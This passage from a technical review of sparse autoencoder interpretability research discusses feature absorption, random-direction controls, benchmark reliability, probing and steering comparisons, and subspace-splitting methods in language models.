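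Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict the size of an SAE's reconstruction error with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, and its direction with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72. At a fixed L0, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant. Both parts made the model predict text worse, roughly in proportion to their size. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. These results fit the idea that a sparse dictionary misses something systematic, but they don't show what it is.

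Squared error also depends on the scale of each coordinate. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied this near a network's output, where the final weights can amplify some directions much more than others. If the network amplifies one direction 100 times as much as another, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error after amplification as an error of the same original size in the second. In one synthetic experiment, undoing the amplification before training the SAE raised the average match with the known features from 0.506 to 0.913. In another, where the features were sparse in the amplified coordinates, it lowered the match from 0.836 to 0.482. The choice of scale, like dictionary size, therefore affects which features an SAE finds.

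### Whether any size gives the true units

If SAEs were finding a network's true units, a small dictionary might contain some of them, and a larger one might contain the same units plus others. Leask and colleagues tested this by transferring latents between dictionaries, which they called stitching. They took latents from a larger SAE whose directions were unlike any in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. Adding all of them reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by about 10%, so its dictionary had missed real information.

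They then tested whether the latents in a large dictionary were as simple as possible. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active at once, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. In an example that Chanin and colleagues quote from related work, a latent for "Einstein" splits into parts that include "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would produce a part like the last one, because the direction for a specific word would also encode the word's first letter.

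The two tests suggest that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones contain compounds. These results are good reason to doubt that increasing D will eventually produce a final list of units. But the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and it is itself an SAE whose size researchers chose. Shi and colleagues also point out that the meta-SAE decomposes decoder directions without testing whether the network uses the pieces.

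Latents can also differ between two SAEs of the same size. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random seeds and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the matched latents can still be up to about 45 degrees apart.

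Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but they were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. Two runs could therefore produce the same plane but different pairs of directions spanning it, as when the axes of a Gaussian code are rotated. In a synthetic model, Gerasimov and colleagues recovered a known subspace even though the individual latents changed from run to run.

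A label for an unstable latent may therefore not carry over to another SAE, even if both SAEs contain the same information. Bhalla and colleagues also found that decoder directions agreed only weakly between dictionaries overall, but better within the region for a single concept. Stability also depended on the training loss. SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output learned different latents from seed to seed, while those trained to reconstruct activations were stable.

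Runs can also agree because of how they were initialized. Brzozowski and Chung found that all runs of one type of SAE, reputed to be stable, started from the same initial dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before any training. When the runs started from independent dictionaries, this type was no more stable than the alternatives.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of several sizes, trained together, so researchers don't have to choose a single size. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation vector on their own, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all these groups.

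This discourages absorption because the general latents in the first group must reconstruct the input without the specific latents outside it. In the parent-and-child example, suppose latent 1 forms the first group and both latents form the second. When both features are present, latent 1 alone reconstructs only (1 − δ)w₁, so the first group's average error is 0.2(1 + δ²). Absorption raises this error by 0.2δ² and lowers an L1 penalty by 0.2λδ. The total is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, that gives δ = 0.1 instead of 1, so a little absorption remains.

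The calculation keeps latent 1's direction fixed at w₁. If training can change that direction, it favors hedging in the first group, as it would in any other one-latent dictionary. Nesting can therefore reduce absorption in the general latents while making them more likely to mix in correlated features.

In SAEBench, a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK did best on five of the eight measures with 40 to 200 active latents, though its reconstruction was slightly worse than the ordinary version's. Above 200 active latents, it was often no longer the best. Its advantage in removing the gender clue did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model representing the tested concepts less well.

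Nesting also assumes that the features form a hierarchy. Shi and colleagues report that nesting made no difference on board-game models, where the true properties are known. In a synthetic test with unrelated, equally common features, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions and Matryoshka 0.03%. Such data are unlike language, but the result shows that the nested groups can impose a hierarchy that the data don't have.

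### Choosing the size by description length

Another approach treats the SAE as a way of compressing activations, and prefers the dictionary that describes them in the fewest bits at a fixed reconstruction error. For each active latent, the description must identify which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and give its strength, which takes B bits. The total is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

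The cost of describing the dictionary itself becomes negligible when it's spread over enough activations.

With B = 7, an SAE with 4,096 latents, 60 of them active, needs 60 × (7 + 12) = 1,140 bits per token. With 65,536 latents, each active one needs 23 bits instead of 19, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it reaches the same error with fewer than 50 active latents. Minimizing description length therefore keeps the dictionary from growing without limit, because each extra latent slightly increases the number of bits needed to identify the active ones.

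Minimising description length can also help avoid unnecessary combinations. Suppose two independent features each occur on 10% of inputs. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when both features occur reduces the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19, which improves sparsity. But it lengthens the description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits, counting only whether each latent is on and ignoring its strength. If the two features occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent instead shortens the description to 0.68 bits.

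Minimising description length doesn't necessarily prevent absorption. In the parent-and-child example, coding the two latents separately takes 1.72 bits without absorption and 1.60 bits with it, so description length favours the same solution as sparsity. If the code includes the child only when the parent is present, keeping both features takes 1.49 bits. This improvement comes from building the hierarchy into the code, so the method needs a dictionary designed around a hierarchy.

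On MNIST, the shortest descriptions came from latents for line segments, rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. This is sensible, but digits are far simpler than a language model's activations.

### Masking some of the text

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, changed the training data instead. They randomly replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They hoped this would disrupt which features occur together and so make absorption less useful.

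They used Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. On their absorption score, higher is better:

| Active latents | Pythia-160M, normal → masked | Gemma-2-2B, normal → masked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 90.8 → 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 97.4 → 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 99.0 → 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 99.2 → 99.0 |

Masking helped most in the sparsest SAEs, which had the most absorption before masking. On Gemma it made the score slightly worse at 80 and 160 active latents. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. With 20 active latents, masking also helped classifiers trained on the latents do better on unfamiliar data, but classifiers trained directly on the activations still outperformed them.

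The explanation is less convincing than the result. Masking can break a chance association between neighbouring words, but "short" always starts with S, so masking can't break that association. Replacing 30% of tokens at random removes parent and child features at the same rate, so the incentive to absorb remains. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested only one dictionary size, so it isn't clear whether masking would offset the extra absorption in larger dictionaries.

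### Decomposing the weights instead

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. It looks for simple components that add up to the original weight matrices, with only a few needed for any one input. The most recent version that Shi and colleagues describe (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-one components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another.

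One decomposition of a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters used a budget of 38,912 components. When the decomposition was repeated with half, twice and four times that budget, the number of components in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. In transcoders trained for comparison, the number of live latents grew with dictionary size.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to a stricter training requirement. An SAE can split a feature into narrow latents without interference on other inputs, because an inactive latent contributes nothing. A weight component, however, is part of the network on every input. If the method marks some components as unimportant for an input, the output must stay the same whether each is removed, partly kept or fully kept, in any combination. A component that helps in one narrow context but distorts the output in others would not meet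 this requirement.

This is the best evidence here that splitting need not continue as the budget grows. But a stable count doesn't show that each run found the same components, or that they're the right ones. The trained decomposition also only partly met the requirement. In a 320-step search, Bushnaq and colleagues found sets of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output. Some mechanisms span several components, which someone still has to group. Nobody has reported a stable count for a larger model.

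## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's features? Tests against random and simple baselines

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and have latents with convincing labels even if its directions are not the ones the network uses. Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers test SAEs indirectly. They train SAEs on synthetic data with known features, compare them with controls built on random directions, and check whether they outperform simpler methods on useful tasks.

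### A synthetic test with 3,200 known directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made activation vectors by summing about 20 of them at a time with varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, to match the data. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest decoder direction.

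In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the second version, the most common features appeared in about one in 16 inputs and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

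Explained variance can be high here because it weights each feature by how often it occurs. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE that misses every rare feature can still reconstruct most of the data.

The data are also unusually crowded. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so when 20 features are on at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature has interference of about 0.1 × √20, or 0.45. That is enough to make about 40 absent features appear to be on at strength 1 or more. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives interference of only 0.26.

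Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK found nearly all the directions in equally crowded data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. With 20 active latents, its average similarity to the true directions was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. The "9% recovery" result therefore applies to only three SAE designs.

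### Controls with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three controls on real activations. The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value and trains the rest. The frozen encoder keeps the encoder weights random and trains the activation thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder trains each decoder direction but keeps its cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned the network's features, ordinary SAEs should easily beat all three controls on those scores.

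The main results use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents. The automated interpretability score here measures how accurately a language model can use a latent's label to sort 100 passages, half of which activate the latent. The best controls scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The probing test predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single most useful latent. The best controls scored 0.69 on this test, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

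On RAVEL, a test of causal editing, the control scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72. The test replaces some latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.

These figures don't all come from the same control. The 0.69 on probing belongs to the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 on editing to the soft-frozen one. For BatchTopK with 160 active latents, the averages over three seeds were:

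| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on editing, because it changes none of the chosen facts and preserves all the others. The frozen decoder scores 0.55, and its improvement over doing nothing is about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

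The same floor makes the results from other layers hard to use. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE and every control scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. One of the Llama controls explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527.

Across all layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Saying that the controls match trained SAEs is therefore too strong, but the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if high scores required the right directions.

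### What the controls still learn

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can be 0.8 times the start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can give the latent a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature. This is nearly 30 times the 0.02 typical of two random directions.

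Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has less than a 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of being able to match an arbitrary feature exactly, but it could still match one partially. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a feature, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. So a rough direction seems to be enough for a good score, which is a weaker claim than saying a random direction is enough.

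The frozen-decoder control has random decoder directions, but its encoder still learns when each latent should fire. Automated interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, so the frozen encoder is the fairer control for them. It did clearly worse on interpretability, with about 30% of its sampled latents scoring above 0.7. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance, perhaps because almost any concept will match some of the 73,728 latents by luck.

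Even if these objections are right, a clear label and a good probing score show that a latent fires in a recognisable context, but they are weak evidence that the network uses the latent's decoder direction. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves, and they recommend reporting the three controls alongside any new design.

After 5% of its training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. An SAE can therefore reach most of its final reconstruction score before its decoder directions have moved far.

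### Scores that rank a perfect dictionary low

Some of the scores also prove unreliable in tests that use no random control. Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He first ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The spread in scores shows how large a difference between two single runs must be to count as more than seed noise.

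| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Removing a spurious clue (SCR), 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted damage to a probe (TPP), 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The SCR test deletes latents linked to gender from a classifier of professions. TPP deletes the latents most important to one probe and checks whether related probes still work. The smallest reliable difference in TPP scores is almost as large as the score itself.

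The table also helps interpret the comparisons with random controls. The 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder on one-latent probing is too small to detect from single runs on five datasets, but a similar gap in automated interpretability is large enough to be real.

For the second check, Chanin tracked the scores during training. With 500 latents deleted, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents.

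The third check used synthetic data with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and added a perfect dictionary of 4,096 true directions and their exact strengths. This dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at its standard setting. With 500 latents, SCR tended to fall as the SAEs' latents matched the true directions better, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP at its standard setting had no correlation with how well they matched.

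One-latent probing did better, with a correlation of 0.70 when the task was to detect a single known feature. Probing with 16 latents did not distinguish between SAEs, because accuracy was above 99% for nearly all of them, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This fits the finding that probes can still be accurate on a control with poor directions.

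Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. That removes part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, whose lead in SAEBench included the gender test. The remaining scores are also poor at detecting small differences in design. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The synthetic check couldn't cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, because they need real text or a real model.

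### Tasks and games where the answer is known

A better test would use a real network whose representations are already partly known. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a task in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer depends on which names appear and where, so they could compute a dictionary for those properties from labels. They then tested whether editing a few SAE latents controlled the model's answer as edits with the labelled dictionary did.

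In this kind of test, an SAE with a frozen decoder reportedly does markedly worse than a trained one. This would match the frozen decoder's low score on RAVEL, because in both cases an edit moves the activation vector along decoder directions, so it depends on those directions being right in a way that probing doesn't. The evidence covers only one narrow task with a simple sentence pattern.

Models trained on records of chess or Othello games offer many more known properties to test against. In earlier work with other colleagues, Karvonen tested how well SAEs recover the state of the board, using the coverage score later applied to MoE-X. The SAEs recovered far more of the board than SAEs trained on a network with random weights did, so they had picked up something the network learned. But they recovered less than linear probes trained with labels.

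The comparison with a random network is useful because automated interpretability can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers still had interpretable latents. Text has a lot of structure of its own, so a latent that responds to one word can get a good label regardless of what the network does with that word. This should be less of a problem in chess, where a fact about the board is harder to infer from the last move alone.

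Even here, people choose which facts about the board an SAE should recover. The Othello probes worked much better with the label "my piece" than with "white", so an SAE that had found the features the network uses would score badly if it were tested against labels like "white".

### Linear probes on harmful requests

Most uses of SAEs involve neither board games nor fixed sentence patterns, so other researchers tested whether SAEs do a practical job better than a simpler method. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported one such test in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals.

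They trained probes on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to do best on the new data, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental clues.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe generalized better, ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time on the new data. The best single latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar data but carried over less well to new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

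Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. On the new data, this lowered the probe's ranking score by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the retrained ones. The probe could use every direction rather than only a few latents, so the score fell because the SAE had discarded relevant information.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on a much wider range of datasets. As Smith and colleagues summarise the results, SAE probes rarely won, and when they did it was mostly when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. They did best on simple concepts that matched a single latent. Bricken and others had found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when the probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, but Kantamneni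 and colleagues found that this method doesn't systematically beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

In the comments on the DeepMind post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that they test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts. That could be false whichever interpretability method supplies the concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe.

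A member of the DeepMind team replied that it would have been acceptable for the SAEs to come a close second, but that such a clear gap suggests they failed to find the right concept. Smith and colleagues allow that the model may instead have no single feature for harmful intent, and that the linear probe may combine many features. In that case the SAE could be working as intended.

Marks seems right about the probes limited to a few latents, since they can't distinguish a bad SAE from a concept with many parts. But his objection doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstructions, because a complete decomposition would have kept the information that the reconstructions lost.

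### Steering and the answer to AxBench

SAEs first became famous for steering, through the Golden Gate Bridge latent. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a method gets no credit for inserting the concept into an answer that is incoherent or ignores the instruction.

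SAE steering scored below several simple methods. One of these takes the difference between average activations on texts with and without the target concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench tested SAEs with poor labels, which a language model had written for the latents. They instead labelled latents with the tags that users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured the fraction of each post's tokens on which a latent fires and checked how well that fraction predicts each tag. They dropped tags with few posts and latents with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags.

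They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas they say AxBench used one strength for all latents. With these changes, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B still did worse than prompting, but it came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting improved on the Stack Exchange tags, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than an automatic label, so LoRA might have improved too. Choosing the 50 best matches also limits the test to concepts that SAEs represent well.

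The rating for including the concept supports Jørgensen and Hansen's position better. With the new labels, SAE steering scored nearly as well as prompting on this rating, while a large gap remained with the old labels. They also tested the latents their method had selected using the old labels, and these steered better than random latents. AxBench therefore seems to have understated what a well-chosen latent can do. But the better result needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen also call steering a kind of controlled damage that is less useful in production.

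### Whether readable latents steer better

If SAEs find the network's own features, we might expect the most interpretable SAEs to also steer best. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE for automated interpretability and for AxBench steering, then compared SAEs in pairs to see how often the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score.

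The rank correlation was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents, and disappeared in those with 520 or more. These subgroups contain only 15 SAEs each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

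A weak link makes sense because only steering depends on the decoder direction. A latent that detects commas could have a perfect label and almost no effect on what the model writes next.

To find latents that do affect the model's output, Wang and colleagues then amplified each latent and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. Choosing latents by this measure improved steering by about 53% on average over the best previous selection method. Among the chosen latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

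Part of that fall could be statistical, because steering scores may differ less between SAEs once each SAE is represented by its best latents, and noise would then matter more. Either way, an interpretability score is a poor guide to choosing an SAE for steering, and researchers who want to steer should measure the steering effect directly.

### Finding what nobody thought to label

Someone has to name a concept before training a probe for it. The main remaining argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody was looking for. In the DeepMind project, for example, one of the latents that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before making their comparison, so the linear probe's success on new data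 was partly due to an SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A single latent was about as accurate as the official labels, because many of the labels were wrong.

The problem that the random controls exposed largely doesn't affect discoveries about data. Once a latent has led researchers to suspect that two datasets differ in their use of question marks, anyone can count them, whether or not the network uses the latent's decoder direction. Whether the network uses that direction matters much more when the discovery is about the model. Researchers then need a steering test, like OpenAI's on its toxic-persona latent, as well as a clear label.

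Simpler methods can also be used for discovery in place of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues could find accidental clues in a dataset by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary linear probe. Marks mentions an exercise in which researchers tried to work out what was wrong with a model, and searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. Both methods take much less compute than training an SAE.

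In the synthetic test, the features that SAEs missed were overwhelmingly the rare ones, and an unexpected behaviour worth discovering may well be rare too. Finding no latent for a behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. Absorption adds to the problem, because a latent with the right label can fail to activate on some of the cases that matter.

Marks attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems. He sees more value in removing a known influence when no available data isolate it. For example, if every doctor in a dataset is male and every nurse is female, a probe trained on the labels can't learn to tell gender from profession, but a person can read descriptions of the latents and delete those about gender. A DeepMind researcher doubted that this problem would arise often, since people could put the same effort into collecting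 better data. Deleting gendered words from the text also did well on the standard version of this task. SCR, the SAEBench score based on the task, is one of the two scores that failed Chanin's audit.

Another reply in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group data in useful ways even though the groups need not be its true categories, and Marks agreed. On that view, SAEs should be compared with other ways of generating hypotheses to test. Researchers could hide known flaws in several models and datasets, then count how many flaws people find in a fixed time using an SAE, a frozen-decoder control or a plain text search.

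## Splitting a language model's activations into subspaces

A sparse autoencoder treats each part of a representation as a single direction. Some properties need several directions, so other methods split the space into subspaces that can each hold many related features.

### When one direction is too small a unit

Engels and colleagues found that some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the months on another. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51 degrees apart. Along a direction pointing at Monday, the reading is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Distinguishing Tuesday from Sunday takes a second direction at right angles to the first, where their readings are 0.78 and −0.78. Neither direction has a sensible label, but together they identify the day, and moving forward by one day is always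 the same rotation.

An SAE could instead have one latent for each day of the week. Each would be easy to label, but the dictionary would not show that the seven latents represent values of the same property, or that Sunday is next to Monday.

Separate latents are also awkward to edit. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) gives the example of a latent for "the previous token is John". If someone also turns on the latent for "the previous token is Mary", the activation vector represents both names. Replacing John with Mary requires turning off the John latent too, but the SAE doesn't record that the two exclude each other.

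*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes work by Bhalla and colleagues there on how SAEs represent curved shapes. They trained an SAE on synthetic data containing spheres, Möbius strips and other shapes, and varied how many latents it used for each reconstruction. Sometimes each latent covered a single spot on a shape (shattering), and sometimes a few latents acted as coordinates for the whole shape (compact capture). In between, latents covered overlapping regions of different sizes (dilution).

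They observed dilution in real language models. For example, a latent labeled as cold weather fired at one end of a temperature curve, and a latent labeled as extreme heat fired at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that there is a curve.

Bhalla and colleagues try to recover whole shapes by grouping latents whose firing patterns depend on each other and examining the space each group spans. They found several curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Rare latents are probably harder to group this way. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 100,000 would fire together only once in ten billion tokens on average, so never seeing them together is little evidence that they exclude each other.

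### Features that never occur together

Huang and Hahn look for groups of features directly in the activations, without training an SAE. They start from the observation that superposition does little harm when features never occur together.

Many features are mutually exclusive. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a", so a network can store all the possible previous tokens in a small subspace with overlapping directions. But every token has both a position in the text and a previous token, so these two kinds of information would constantly interfere if they overlapped. Huang and Hahn therefore expect a network to give each group of mutually exclusive features its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Such a subspace is like a variable in a program, and the features in it are the variable's possible values.

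They checked this in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using 40 features in 12 dimensions, split into two groups of 20. On each input, each group had a 75% chance of containing exactly one active feature, and otherwise had none. After training, features in the same group overlapped, but the two groups occupied perpendicular subspaces of about five dimensions each. The network left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained.

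This separation depended on how often both groups were active together, which was on 56% of inputs. When Huang and Hahn made each group active on only 25% of inputs, both were active on just 6%, and their subspaces overlapped slightly. In another version, with four groups in ten dimensions, the network had too few dimensions to keep all the groups separate and stored two of them in superposition.

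The same pressure probably applies to language models. The position of a chess piece and the dose of a drug rarely matter in the same text, so keeping their representations perpendicular would help a model little. Perpendicular representations are more plausible for properties that apply to nearly every token, such as its position in the text or the token before it.

### Learning where to cut

Huang and Hahn's method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), needs only activation vectors. It learns a matrix R that rotates (and possibly reflects) each vector h, then splits Rh into blocks of consecutive coordinates. The aim is to place each group of features in its own block.

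A simple example shows why distances between neighbours can reveal the right rotation. Suppose h has two coordinates, and each independently takes one of 100 values. In a sample of 1,000 vectors, about ten share each value of each coordinate, so almost every vector has a neighbour at distance zero on each axis. After a rotation by 30 degrees, the 10,000 possible combinations land at 10,000 different positions on each new axis. About 90% of the vectors then have no exact match, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is larger.

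For GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, Huang and Hahn started with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. At each step they took 128 vectors and searched up to about 410,000 others for the nearest neighbour of each, separately in every block. They then adjusted R, keeping it a rotation, to shorten the average distance between the vectors and their nearest neighbours.

The right block sizes are unknown, so NDM also merges blocks during training. In the best GPT-2 run, merging began after 20,000 steps. Every 8,000 steps, Huang and Hahn estimated the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divided it by the number of dimensions in the pair. They merged pairs that scored above 0.04, a few at a time, until none were left. Merging doesn't change R, but afterwards a neighbour has to be close in the combined block.

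The mutual-information estimate also comes from distances between neighbours, so it needs no helper network. Huang and Hahn tried training the rotation against a neural estimator instead, but this did not reduce the mutual information much.

On the toy model with two groups, NDM found two blocks of six dimensions, and each block depended on only one group. It came close to the correct split in larger toy models with up to 400 features, though training sometimes got stuck with a block that mixed two groups.

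### Why short distances suggest independence

Huang and Hahn justify NDM partly through total correlation, here the sum of the block entropies minus the entropy of the whole vector. A rotation doesn't stretch or compress the data, so it leaves the entropy of the whole vector unchanged. Any rotation that lowers the sum of the block entropies therefore lowers the total correlation by the same amount. A standard entropy estimate uses the average logarithm of the distance to the nearest neighbour, because tightly packed points have low entropy. Shorter nearest-neighbour distances within blocks should therefore mean less dependence between the blocks.

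This argument is only heuristic, because NDM minimises the distances and not their logarithms. Suppose two one-dimensional blocks have typical neighbour distances of 20 and 0.2. A rotation that changes these to 19 and 0.4 lowers their sum by 0.8, which is an improvement under NDM's loss. But it raises the sum of their logarithms, and so the estimated total correlation, by 0.64 nats. NDM therefore gives blocks with large distances more weight than they should have under the theory. The standard estimate also multiplies each block's average logarithm by its number of dimensions, a factor that NDM's loss leaves out.

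Huang and Hahn report that adding the logarithm did not help in early experiments. The estimated mutual information between blocks in GPT-2 also fell considerably after training, so the approximation seems to work well enough for that model.

Low total correlation can't determine the block sizes by itself, because merging two blocks always removes their mutual information from the total, and a single block of all 768 dimensions would have a total correlation of zero. The merging threshold therefore sets how finely NDM divides the space. Checking blocks in pairs can also miss a dependence that appears only among three or more.

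The method also needs activations that cluster around particular values or lines. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians with equal variance, all rotations would give the same distances, so NDM could not distinguish between them.

### Five tests in GPT-2 small

Other researchers had already traced how GPT-2 small performs two tasks, so Huang and Hahn knew what information certain layers carry. The tasks are completing the sentence about Mary and John and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

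To find the block containing the start year, they also ran the model on the sentence with 1701 in place of 1732. They copied one block at a time from this run into the original run and let the model finish. Copying one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points. Another block lowered it by 5.4 points, and none of the other 11 lowered it by more than 1.9.

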